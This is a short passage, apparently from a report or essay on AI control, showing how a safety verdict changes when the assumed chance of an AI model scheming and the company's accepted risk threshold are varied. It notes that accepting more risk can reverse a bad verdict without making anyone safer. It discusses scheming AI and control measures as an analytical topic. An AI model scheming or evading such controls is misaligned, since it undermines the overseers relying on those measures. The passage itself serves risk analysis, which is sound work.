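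Small changes can also change the verdict when combined. Raising the chance of scheming to 35% doesn't change it, and neither does lowering the accepted risk to 3%. Doing both does, because the risk is then 3.5%, above the accepted 3%. A company can also reverse a bad verdict by accepting more risk, which doesn't make anyone safer. If the AI is unexpectedly good at hacking and the risk is 8%, a company that fears its rival enough to accept 10% will conclude that its control measures are sufficient.
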